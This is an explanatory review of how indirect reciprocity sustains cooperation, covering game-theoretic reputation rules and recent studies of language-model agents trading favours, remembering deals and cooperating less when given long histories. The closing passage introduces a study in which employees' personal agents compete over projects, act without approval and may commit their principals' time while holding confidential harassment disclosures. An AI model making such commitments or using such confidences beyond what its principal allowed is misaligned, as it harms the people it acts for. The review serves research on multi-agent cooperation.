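Another solution is to let agents choose whom to help. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled donors that could give to anyone in their group or to no one. Cooperation was almost complete, whereas random pairing led to cycles. If A and D both ask C for a slot, C can give it to D, which has the better record, and still raise its own score. This works only if C has another agent to help and doesn't lose score for turning A down.

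### When are records of an agent's own actions enough?

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, proved that a large community can sustain cooperation even if agents see what their partners did in the past but not whom they did it to. The result holds even with some errors in actions or records. In the equilibrium Takahashi constructed, agents never strictly prefer helping to refusing.

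For the computing slots with w = 0.9, agents could achieve this by always helping partners with a good image and helping those with a bad image 59% of the time. An agent that refused would save 1 now but face a 41% chance of refusal each time it needed help before its next turn as donor, for an expected loss of 1. It would therefore lose nothing by following the rule, but it would do equally well by ignoring its partner's record.

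Awaya (2014) points out in *Community enforcement with observation costs* that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's record costs anything. Agents in that result do equally well whether they cooperate or defect, so they have no reason to pay for the information. Awaya restores cooperation by also letting agents exchange costless messages.

Agents have a positive reason to discriminate only if refusing is more profitable against some partners than against others. Economists study this in a prisoner's dilemma where both agents decide at the same time, with payoffs scaled so that each gets 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. An agent gains g by refusing a partner that helps, and saves l by refusing a partner that refuses.

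Agents have more reason to refuse a partner they expect to refuse them if g < l, and more reason to refuse one they expect to help them if g > l. In the donation game, refusing saves c whether the partner helps or refuses, so g = l = c/(b − c), which is 0.5 for the computing slots.

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied agents that see a small random sample of a partner's past actions. They assumed that a few agents follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. If an agent gains more by refusing a partner who helps than by refusing one who refuses (g > l), the only equilibrium that survives in their main model is for all the other agents to refuse. Agents would gain most by refusing partners with good records, so an agent that always refused would receive more help than one that sometimes helped.

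An agent gains g by refusing a partner who helps, and loses l by helping a partner who refuses. If g < l, cooperation can survive when agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. They help if they see no refusals and refuse if they see two or more. After a single refusal, some help and some do not. In the donation game g = l, and Heller and Mohlin treat it as an exception.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, set a stronger requirement for equilibrium, that every agent must strictly prefer the action the rule prescribes, whatever its own record and its partner's. They considered rules under which two agents help each other only if both have good records, and bad records are permanent. The simplest of these counts an agent's refusals and treats its record as bad once the count reaches a limit K.

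If the limit K is too low, mistakes soon give most agents a bad record. If it is too high, an agent with few refusals can refuse freely until it nears the limit. An agent one refusal short of the limit must also prefer refusing a partner with a bad record to helping it, even though the refusal will ruin its own record. That is possible only if helping such a partner means a large loss. Clark and colleagues found that when agents stay in the population long and mistakes are rare, these rules can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l). At most a share l/(1 + l) of agents then have good records.

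To see what this requires, suppose that A and B each contribute a slot to a joint job. As before, each gets 2 if both help, and an agent that refuses while the other helps gets 3. If a lone contribution goes to waste, an agent may lose more than 1 by helping a partner that refuses. Changing only this loss gives the following results:

| Loss from helping a partner that refuses | g | l | Can records of own actions alone sustain cooperation? |
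|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| 1 (donation game) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Only if agents are indifferent |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes in Heller and Mohlin's model, but not under the rules that Clark and colleagues studied |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes in both |

In the last case, up to 71% of agents can have good records under the rules of Clark and colleagues. Two agents help each other only when both have good records, which happens in about half of all meetings. With g = 0.5, these rules work only if the loss from helping a partner that refuses exceeds 2, but A loses only 1 by giving up a slot, whatever the other agent does.

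Records can support cooperation in more games if they also show how an agent's past partners behaved. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the condition then becomes g < (l + 1)/2, which for the donation game means that b must be more than twice c. A slot worth 3 meets this condition, but one worth 1.5 does not. If records instead leave out what an agent did to partners that refused, cooperation becomes possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because agents can then refuse a refuser without harming their reputation. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) likewise found that records can support a wider range of behaviour if they depend on both agents' actions in a meeting.

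### Do people use image scores?

Experiments suggest that people reward a good image score. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times. The donor saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions, then could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. The researchers told the students they would not meet the same person with the roles reversed.

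In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher scores on average than those who got nothing. Students who rarely gave money gave it only to recipients with very high scores. The experiment easily met the condition q > c/b, since every donor could see the full record and c/b was 1/2.

Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and found that information about a partner's past play may not increase cooperation by itself. They estimated that some participants always refused to cooperate.

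The results from the Swiss students fit standing as well as image scoring, since under both rules people help those who have helped others. Milinski and other researchers published an experiment in 2001 designed to distinguish the two. In each of 23 groups, six participants played 16 rounds with a seventh player who had secret instructions always to refuse help. Under either rule, participants should refuse to help the seventh player. Under image scoring, those participants should then receive less help from others, but under standing their refusal was justified and should not count against them.

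Participants who had refused the seventh player were refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also refused other people less often, as if to repair their scores. In 12 of the groups, the researchers showed participants how a recipient's own earlier recipients had behaved, which is the information needed to recognise a justified refusal. This made no obvious difference, perhaps because all participants had already watched every earlier round.

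Milinski suggests that people use image scores because they rarely have complete information outside the laboratory. To decide whether someone's last refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the person they refused to help was in good standing. That may depend on whether an earlier refusal was justified, and so on, so one missing interaction can make the question impossible to answer. If an observer misses a few decisions by someone with an image score of +15, the score they work out will still be clearly positive.

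## What do standing rules add, and what information do they need?

Standing, unlike an image score, depends on whom an agent refuses. An agent loses its good standing if it refuses someone in good standing, but not if it refuses someone in bad standing. An agent in bad standing can recover by helping someone in good standing. The economist Robert Sugden described this kind of reputation in 1986, and Leimar and Hammerstein compared it with image scoring in 2001.

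In the same example, where cooperation collapsed under image scoring, all four agents start with good reputations and see every decision, and the log records A's attempt to help B as a refusal.

| Round | Agent that asks | Agent that holds the slot | Result | Agents in bad standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A tries to help, but the log shows a refusal | A |
| 2 | A | C | C refuses because A is in bad standing | A |
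| 3 | C | D | D helps | A |
| 4 | D | B | B helps | A |

B misses a slot in round 1 and A misses one in round 2. C's refusal was justified, so D still helps C, and no further slots are missed. A recovers its good standing the next time it gives one of the others a slot.

Large groups benefit in the same way. Suppose again that 5% of attempts to help fail, but the group now uses the simplest standing rule, under which only refusing a good agent is bad. If a share h of agents is in good standing, a donor meets a good agent with probability h and then has a 95% chance of ending the round in good standing. With probability 1 − h it meets a bad agent, refuses and ends the round in good standing. The share settles where h = 0.95h + (1 − h), which is about 95%, whereas under image scoring it falls steadily. *A tale of two defectors* also showed that standing remains evolutionarily stable when agents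 make errors.

Under standing, unlike image scoring, C also has a reason to refuse A in particular. If another round follows with probability 0.9, a good reputation is again worth 2.45 to an agent. C would save 1 and lose 2.45 by refusing a good agent, but it saves 1 and loses nothing by refusing a bad one. C therefore does best by helping good agents and refusing bad ones.

### The leading eight

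Other rules have this property too. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched for them among rules in which an observer's judgement can depend on the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. With two possibilities for each, there are eight situations to judge and 256 ways to judge them. The donor's decision can also depend on both reputations, which allows 16 action rules and 4,096 combinations of judgement and action rules. Not counting copies that swap the labels "good" and "bad", eight combinations, known as the leading eight, keep nearly everyone cooperating and resist every rare alternative.

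The eight rules agree on five of the eight judgements:

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies |

Under all eight, donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. The three judgements that vary can be combined in eight ways, and each way gives one of the rules:

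| Rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | What a bad agent does when a bad one asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L2 Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L3 Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L6 Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
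| L7 Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| L8 Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

When everyone shares the same opinions and errors are very rare, all eight rules are stable as long as b > c. Frequent errors raise the bar. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase derive the condition for Simple Standing and Stern Judging:

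b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]

Here μ is the chance that an observer assigns the wrong reputation, μₑ the chance that an attempt to help fails, and ε the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three are 10%, a favour must be worth at least 1.54 times what the helper gives up. A slot worth 3 times what the helper gives up easily meets this threshold, but one worth 1.5 times falls just short.

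These two rules have the same threshold, but an agent loses more by breaking Stern Judging. Under Simple Standing, an agent that helps another with a bad reputation loses 1. Under Stern Judging, it also loses its own good reputation, for a total loss of 3.45. Of the eight rules, Staying tolerates the widest range of error rates.

### What does an observer have to know?

To judge a refusal, an observer must know who refused whom and whether the agent that asked was in good standing. Under four of the eight rules (Standing, Consistent Standing, Staying and Judging), the observer must also know the standing of the agent that refused, because refusing a bad agent is acceptable only if the refuser is good. Under L4 and L5, the observer needs the helper's standing only to judge help given to a bad agent. Simple Standing and Stern Judging never require the standing of the agent that helps or refuses.

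Whether a refusal counts against an agent depends on the asking agent's standing at the time. Suppose C refuses A at 10:00, when A is in bad standing, and A regains good standing at 10:05 by giving D a slot. An observer that reads the log at 10:10 and looks up A's current standing will wrongly count the refusal against C. To prevent this, the log has to store both agents' standing with every request.

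Observers must also agree in their judgments. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of an agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that assigns a new reputation after each interaction, which everyone then adopts. The authority may be wrong, as the log was in the example, but everyone then shares the error, so they all still see C's refusal of A as justified.

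Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad. Two observers can then use the same rule, see the same refusal and judge it differently.

### How one disagreement spreads

Suppose the four agents use Stern Judging and keep private lists. In round 1, A gives B a slot and the log records this correctly, but C misreads the entry as a refusal. No agent makes another mistake.

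| Round | Agent that asks | Agent that holds the slot | Result | Bad according to A, B and D | Bad according to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A helps, but C sees a refusal | Nobody | A |
| 2 | A | C | C refuses | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | D refuses | C | A, D |
| 4 | D | B | B helps | C | A, B, D |

C considers its refusal in round 2 justified, but the others consider A good, so they think C refused a good agent. When D refuses C in the next round, D is also following the rule, but C still considers itself good and therefore judges D bad. B then helps D, and C judges B bad too, because under Stern Judging, helping a bad agent is bad. From then on, C and the other three never help each other, and no further interaction can change anyone's opinion.

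Under Simple Standing, the first three rounds would go the same way, but C would approve of B's help in round 4. If B then asked C for a slot, C would give B one, and the others would restore C's good standing. C would also restore A's and D's good standing as soon as it saw them help anyone.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also finds that how fast a group recovers from a disagreement depends mainly on how its rule judges a good agent that helps a bad one. Four of the leading eight rules approve of such help. Under a rule that does not, a disagreement about one agent spreads to everyone who helps it.

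Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, describes a "punishment dilemma". Agents have to refuse to help exploiters to sustain cooperation, but without gossip they struggle to agree on whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment.

### The leading eight under private assessment

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated all eight rules with private lists. The donor and recipient always learned of the donor's decision, and every other agent had a 90% chance of seeing it. Each agent that learned of a decision had an independent 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse.

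Hilbe and colleagues first fixed the agents' strategies. Each group of 90 contained 30 agents that followed one of the eight rules, 30 that helped everyone and 30 that refused everyone. They then let populations of 50 evolve, with each favour worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper lost by giving it. Agents tended to copy others that earned more, and occasionally switched to a random strategy. The results below also appear in Schmid (2021), *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*.

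| Rule | Followers' chance of judging another follower good | Followers' chance of judging a refuser good | Average share of followers when strategies evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 Consistent Standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 Simple Standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 Stern Judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
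| L8 Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Under Stern Judging, reputations became random, so agents could no longer use them to decide whom to help. Followers of Judging ended up considering everyone bad and helped nobody. They made up half the population only because they earned as much as the refusers in the other half.

L3 to L6 share a different weakness, which is that a bad agent earns a good reputation by refusing another bad agent. Refusers therefore improve their reputations whenever they meet each other, which happens more often as their numbers grow. Once refusers had taken over, agents following these four rules almost never displaced them.

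A group of cooperating agents that already uses Simple Standing may still be able to keep it, even though the rule could not have spread among agents that refuse to help. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) that Simple Standing can be stable under private assessment, whereas Stern Judging never can.

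Standing and Staying sustained cooperation part of the time. Agents following these rules lost ground to agents that helped everyone, and refusers then exploited those unconditional helpers, much as in the cycles under image scoring. Unconditional helpers have an advantage because they never have to justify a refusal. Followers of Standing considered 97% of them good, but only 88% of one another. If favours are valuable enough, the extra help that unconditional helpers receive outweighs what they lose by helping refusers.

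Consistent Standing did best against unconditional helpers and refusers, but its followers often misjudged each other. Even when everyone followed the rule and saw every interaction, donors helped less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%. A single disagreement always disappears under the rule, but so slowly that new errors occur in the meantime.

Hilbe and colleagues also tested Consistent Standing against small variations of itself. A variant that condemns good agents for refusing bad ones can invade when the recipient of a favour gains between 1.5 and 5 times what the giver gives up, a range that includes the computing slots. People may judge similarly. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001), participants often penalised others for refusing a player who never helped.

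### Can agents repair disagreements?

In direct reciprocity, forgiveness helps agents recover from mistakes. A tit-for-tat agent that occasionally helps after a refusal can end a run of retaliation. Schmid and colleagues tried two kinds of forgiveness with the leading eight. Some agents occasionally helped a recipient they were supposed to refuse under their rule, and others occasionally gave a good reputation to an agent that counted as bad under their rule.

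According to Schmid, forgiving judgements reduced cooperation under every rule. If B forgives A privately and D does not, they disagree about A, as they would if one of them had misread the log. Forgiving actions cause less trouble because everyone can see them. They sometimes raised cooperation slightly, but the leading eight still failed to evolve.

Graded scores worked better in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, where agents add to or subtract from a score according to their rule and treat everyone above a threshold as good. Suppose C has given A a score of 3 and the threshold is 1. If C misreads A's help as a refusal, the score falls to 2 and C still gives A the next slot, so the others never see a refusal that they could misinterpret.

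With graded scores, only four of the leading eight rules evolved and sustained high cooperation even with considerable noise. Schmid concludes that a successful rule must not make it too easy for bad agents to gain a good reputation. Graded scores also respond slowly to real refusals. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* found that the less reputations respond to behaviour, the more a favour must benefit the recipient, relative to what the giver gives up, for cooperation to be stable.

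Agents could also stop asking whether a refusal was justified. Under Schmid's Generous Scoring, observers always approve of help and forgive a refusal with a fixed probability. If observers assign reputations without error, that probability is 1 − c/b, or two thirds for the computing slots. C's opinion of A does not affect how others judge C, so a disagreement about A cannot spread in this way. But as in Takahashi's equilibrium, agents do equally well by helping or refusing, so they have no positive reason to follow the rule.

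Alternatively, an observer can judge a refusal from the donor's point of view. In the example, A, B and D would accept C's refusal as justified because C believed that A was bad. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) found that this kind of empathy promotes cooperation by reducing unjustified refusals. If an observer and a donor disagree about a recipient with probability d, and the observer takes the donor's view half the time, the chance that a disagreement makes the observer misjudge the donor falls to d/2. But the observer must know what the donor believed. If it has to ask, a donor can make any refusal look justified by claiming that it thought the recipient was bad.

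Gossip can bring agents' opinions of one another closer together. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) modelled populations in which agents compare opinions with random peers or consult a single source, and worked out how much gossip is needed for cooperation. A little may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that each agent adopts the opinion of the same source with probability g and otherwise keeps its own. Two agents are certain to agree only if both consulted the source, so the chance of disagreement falls from d to (1 − g²)d. If half the agents consult the source, disagreements fall by only a quarter, and halving them requires about 71% to do so. Gossip can also spread errors and deliberate lies.

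If everyone adopts the opinion of one shared institution, assessment becomes public again. The institution can reduce errors by asking several observers. If three observers each independently misread 5% of decisions, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. Agents must then act on the published reputation even when it contradicts what they saw. If C refuses A because of what C saw, but the institution lists A as good, the refusal again looks unjustified.

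### What happens when people and artificial agents mix?

An artificial agent can act as such a common reference point, but it can also make cooperation worse. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) begins with public assessment. In its simulated population of 100, most agents represented people and tended to copy whoever earned more, while the artificial agents kept a fixed strategy.

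When recipients gained twice what helpers gave up, most of the simulated people refused to help. Replacing four of them with artificial agents that helped good recipients and refused bad ones raised cooperation considerably under image scoring, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. When recipients gained only 1.1 times what helpers gave up, nearly full cooperation under Simple Standing and Stern Judging required about 15% of the population to be artificial, rather than 5%. The artificial agents made it more profitable to discriminate between good and bad recipients, and they gave the others an example to copy. Their effect was similar but weaker when the others could not copy them.

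Artificial agents that helped everyone hardly changed how much the simulated people cooperated, because those who refused to help exploited them. A few artificial agents that always refused to help destroyed any existing cooperation under every rule, even when favours were very valuable.

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) then studied private assessment. Without an artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and only moderate under image scoring. Pires and Santos added one artificial agent, or several that shared all their opinions, and varied how often people dealt with artificial agents.

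If this agent discriminated, cooperation was high under Simple Standing even when only a small share of interactions involved it. Stern Judging required a larger share, at which point cooperation jumped to almost 100%. The artificial agent learned about the simulated people by dealing with them directly, and could tell refusers from helpers more easily than they could. When they dealt with it often enough, most of them began to help everyone and left the artificial agent to refuse refusers.

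As cooperation increased, disagreement about reputations fell under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but rose under Shunning, a stricter rule that approves only of helping good agents. Without an artificial agent, people under Shunning had agreed mainly because they considered nearly everyone bad.

The simulated people judged the artificial agent only by whether it helped, an assumption that Pires and Santos base on research into how people judge machines. When the simulated people instead judged the agent by the same rule they used for each other, cooperation under Simple Standing rose further, but the agent no longer reduced disagreement under Stern Judging. Pires and Santos did not test real people in either study. Their results for private assessment also depend on the artificial agents holding identical opinions, which agents with different owners and separate records would not share.

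### Standing in groups

Some favours benefit several agents at once. Suppose A, B and C can each put 1 into a joint job that doubles the total and divides it equally. Each gains 1 if all three contribute. If only A does not contribute, it gains 1.33 and the others gain 0.33 each. Standing rules for pairs do not cover whether A should contribute when B is in good standing and C is not.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, searched for stable rules in groups of three under public assessment. The most robust rules follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Agents contribute if both partners are good, and a good agent holds back if exactly one partner is bad. This principle fixes five of the 12 judgements in a rule. The other seven can take either value, which gives 128 rules.

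All 128 rules were stable at error rates of 2%, even when the job multiplied contributions by only 1.1, and no other cooperative rule was. The case of two bad partners matters little because it is rare when most agents are good. The principle also held in groups of four, but it makes larger groups more sensitive to bad reputations. If 5% of agents are in bad standing, a good agent has only good partners 90% of the time in groups of three and 86% of the time in groups of four.

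Groups can also get stuck in bad standing. When agents interact in pairs and use the leading eight under public assessment, the share of good reputations eventually reaches the same level wherever it starts. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 rules have a tipping point. If too few agents start with good reputations under these rules, almost everyone ends up in bad standing, because a bad agent can recover only in a group where at least one of its partners is good. The strictest of these rules require both partners to be good. Wei and colleagues found that the tipping point disappears unless observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones. When nearly everyone is in bad standing, an undeserved good reputation gives others the good partner they need to recover.

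## Do AI agents return favours?

Language-model agents have no built-in record of favours. Sen gave the delivery agents a rule for deciding when to help, but a language model has to decide using its training, its instructions and whatever it can remember. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a request and getting a result, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. Tracking favours is useful only between such peers.

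### Goodwill among coding agents

The clearest case of a returned favour comes from the coding agents that shared one machine. Kumar and colleagues put the agents in groups of five and gave each agent 1,000 credits for bidding. A run had up to four tasks, with 25 minutes per task in the basic set-up. The researchers told the agents to decide who went first mainly by bids, but the agents could also exchange private messages before voting on the order.

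Some agents used these messages to make deals about later rounds. When one of these deals came due, the agent that owed the concession gave up an immediate advantage to keep its word. It wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another agent described its deal with a partner as a standing agreement for the rest of the task.

To find out how common this was, Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 records of agents at work, using three language models as judges. They counted the negotiation rounds that showed reciprocity, such as a concession made in exchange for a later one, and those in which an agent passed up a better option out of loyalty to a partner. The figures below cover a single task.

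| Model | Rounds with reciprocity | Rounds with a better option passed up out of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | None |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | None |

The reciprocity figures include offers as well as repayments, so they do not measure what share of promises the agents kept. The loyalty figures come closer to measuring this, and they are lower for every model. The smaller and older models showed almost no reciprocity, and making the smaller ones reason for longer did not produce it.

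GLM-5.3 agents also showed reciprocity only when they could remember earlier rounds, and then in 18% of rounds. Theory predicts this, because agents need a record of past favours to keep track of them. But the judges classified what agents wrote, and agents without memory could not mention earlier deals.

Some agents that had cooperated early in a run later ended up in bidding wars. A self-interested agent would behave this way near the end of its work, when it has less to gain from goodwill. Kumar and colleagues suggest another cause: the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not got the task finished.

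### Trading partners and compromise

Agents can also form lasting relationships by buying and selling. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hired one another for jobs such as coding and data analysis. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM 4.7 Flash each ran five of the agents. Each agent kept notes from round to round and a written summary of its beliefs about the market. Some agents came to specialise in hiring and others in doing the work, and pairs formed reciprocal trading relationships.

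A hiring link between two agents counts as reciprocal here if each has hired the other, whatever their reasons. Each agent had one of five skills, so A and B might hire each other only because each can do what the other cannot. Some agents would also hire each other by chance. If every agent hired 12 of the other 24 at random, on average half of the agents A hired would also have hired A.

The closest thing to a favour in this market is paying the second half of an agreed price. An agent that hires another must pay at least half, and it decides whether to pay the rest after receiving the work. Paying the rest loses the agent money unless it affects later trades, which it can because the market records how much of the agreed price each agent has paid. Liu, Shang and Jin still found persistent friction over payment, alongside profitable trade.

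A more direct test is whether an agent concedes more to a partner that has just conceded. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 pairs of agents with 764 people who had done the same task. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made some cautious and others bold. In each of 60 rounds, each member of a pair chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering more reward but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair then foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the result equally.

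Both the people and the agents moved towards their partners' preferred locations, but the people responded more strongly to their partners' moves. When a partner moved one step, people moved an average of 0.15 steps the other way in the next round, so they answered a concession with one of their own. The agents moved 0.016 steps, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the true figure for agents is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of the human one.

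In a model fitted to their choices, the agents gave their partner's outcome an average weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people, though the weight was zero or negative for 42% of agents. A pair can therefore reach a reasonable compromise even when neither agent is responding to the other's concessions. The result covers only one AI model, and the fixed instructions about risk may have made the agents less flexible. Compromising on risk also differs from giving up a slot, because both agents share the outcome of the joint choice.

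### How long histories reduce cooperation

In theory, an agent loses nothing by remembering more, since it can ignore what it does not need. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this by giving agents histories of different lengths. They used seven open models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and had two or three copies of the same model play each other in four games:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
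- the Public Goods Game, in which agents choose whether to contribute to a shared pool;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which an agent gains by claiming slightly less than its partner;
- the Trust Game, in which one agent hands something over and relies on the other to give part of it back.

The agents could see everyone's decisions from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times, for a total of 756 runs of up to 500 rounds. They told the agents to aim for a high total reward over the long term. They also told them that each round was very likely to be followed by another with the same partners, typically with a probability of 99%. For comparison, when two agents trade computing slots, this probability needs to be only 50% for helping to be worthwhile.

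Most models cooperated little when they could see no earlier rounds, and cooperated more when they could see a few than at any other history length. As the history grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. The table shows the share of cooperative decisions in six of the combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
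|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods Game | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Public Goods Game | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 82% | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 18 declines vary widely in size. One of the smaller ones is Mistral-7B's in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell from 38% with two rounds of history to 35% with 80. With long histories, some models also behaved very differently from one run to the next, and three runs give only a rough measure of this variation.

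Large declines in cooperation reduced the agents' own rewards. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 51% with two rounds of history to 10% with 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Its agents were refusing short-term losses that would have increased their total reward later.

Liu and colleagues think the decline starts with an occasional refusal, which leads the partner to retaliate. Both decisions then stay in the history that the agents see. They soon drop out if the history covers only two rounds, but an agent that sees 80 rounds keeps rereading them before every decision.

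When Liu and colleagues paired a long-memory agent with a short-memory agent in the Trust Game, the long-memory agent cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the gap was 28 percentage points. In the Public Goods Game with GPT-OSS-20B, one short-memory agent kept cooperating 33 points more than its two long-memory partners.

### Why did the agents stop cooperating?

Liu and colleagues counted the kinds of words in the reasoning that agents wrote before each decision. Agents with long histories wrote less about trust and keeping cooperation going, but not noticeably more about betrayal and risk. In GPT-OSS-20B, language about trust and keeping cooperation going fell by 57%. Agents also used a larger share of words about the long term in the combinations where cooperation held up. With 80 rounds of history, that share averaged 0.50 in those combinations and 0.34 in the rest.

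This is only a correlation, since an agent that has decided to cooperate will naturally write about the benefits of cooperation. To test for a cause, Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B extra training on examples of long-term reasoning from the Public Goods Game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose from 50% to 100% in that game. It also rose in the three games not used in the training, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

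Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their reasoning, not their decisions, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to value the future, or simply to cooperate. It cannot have learned just to repeat a particular answer, because the cooperative choice has a different label in the other games. Pairing the trained model with a partner that always refuses would help tell these two possibilities apart. An agent that values the future should soon stop helping such a partner, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

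Two other tests show that length alone does not explain why agents cooperate less after long histories. When Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round history with invented cooperation, agents cooperated much more, even though the history was just as long. Long histories also generally affected agents less when they had to decide without writing out their reasoning. In the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without written reasoning and 7% of the time with it, the largest gap in the study. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use much of their written reasoning to list past refusals, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

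### What should an agent with a long favour record read?

An agent can store every request it has exchanged with a partner, but it does not have to read them all before each decision. Suppose A has asked B for 40 slots and received 36, and B has asked A for 40 and received 38. Under Sen's rule, A's balance is 36 × 3 − 38 × 1 = 70, and A is almost certain to agree to the next request. If A instead reads the full log, it finds six refusals, and an agent like those in the *Memory Curse* experiments might focus on them and refuse.

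A high balance would make A slow to react if B stopped helping. A could read the balance together with the last few entries, which would show a recent change without including every old quarrel. Liu and colleagues suggest further research on summaries and selective forgetting. Their experiments varied how many rounds an agent could see, so they do not show how well a balance would work.

Deleting old entries can also destroy useful information. An agent that sees only the last two rounds cannot recognise the return of a favour it did ten rounds ago. The coding agents on the shared machine sometimes gave way early to claim a better slot for a heavier job later, which they could not have done with a two-round memory.

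Kumar and colleagues found that reciprocity needs memory, and Liu and colleagues found that more memory often reduces cooperation, but the two findings are compatible. The coding agents carried a selection of past events from one task to the next in notes and reports they wrote themselves, whereas the agents in the four games received a complete list of moves. The models that showed the most reciprocity on the shared machine were also newer and more capable than those that played the games.

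All of these agents kept the same partners. CoopEval, a benchmark for ways to sustain cooperation, found that language models cooperate even less when their partners change between rounds, which is when reputations would have to help.

### Favours promised in a principal's name

When an agent promises a favour, it may be promising its principal's time. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports this in a simulated company where four employees left their personal agents to divide up two projects. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues in confidence that they did not want to work with a third, Bob, who had harassed them. One of the two women had to work with him, so their agents competed for the other project. Each agent could read its employee's earlier messages and calendar, and had general instructions to handle the matter without waiting for approval.

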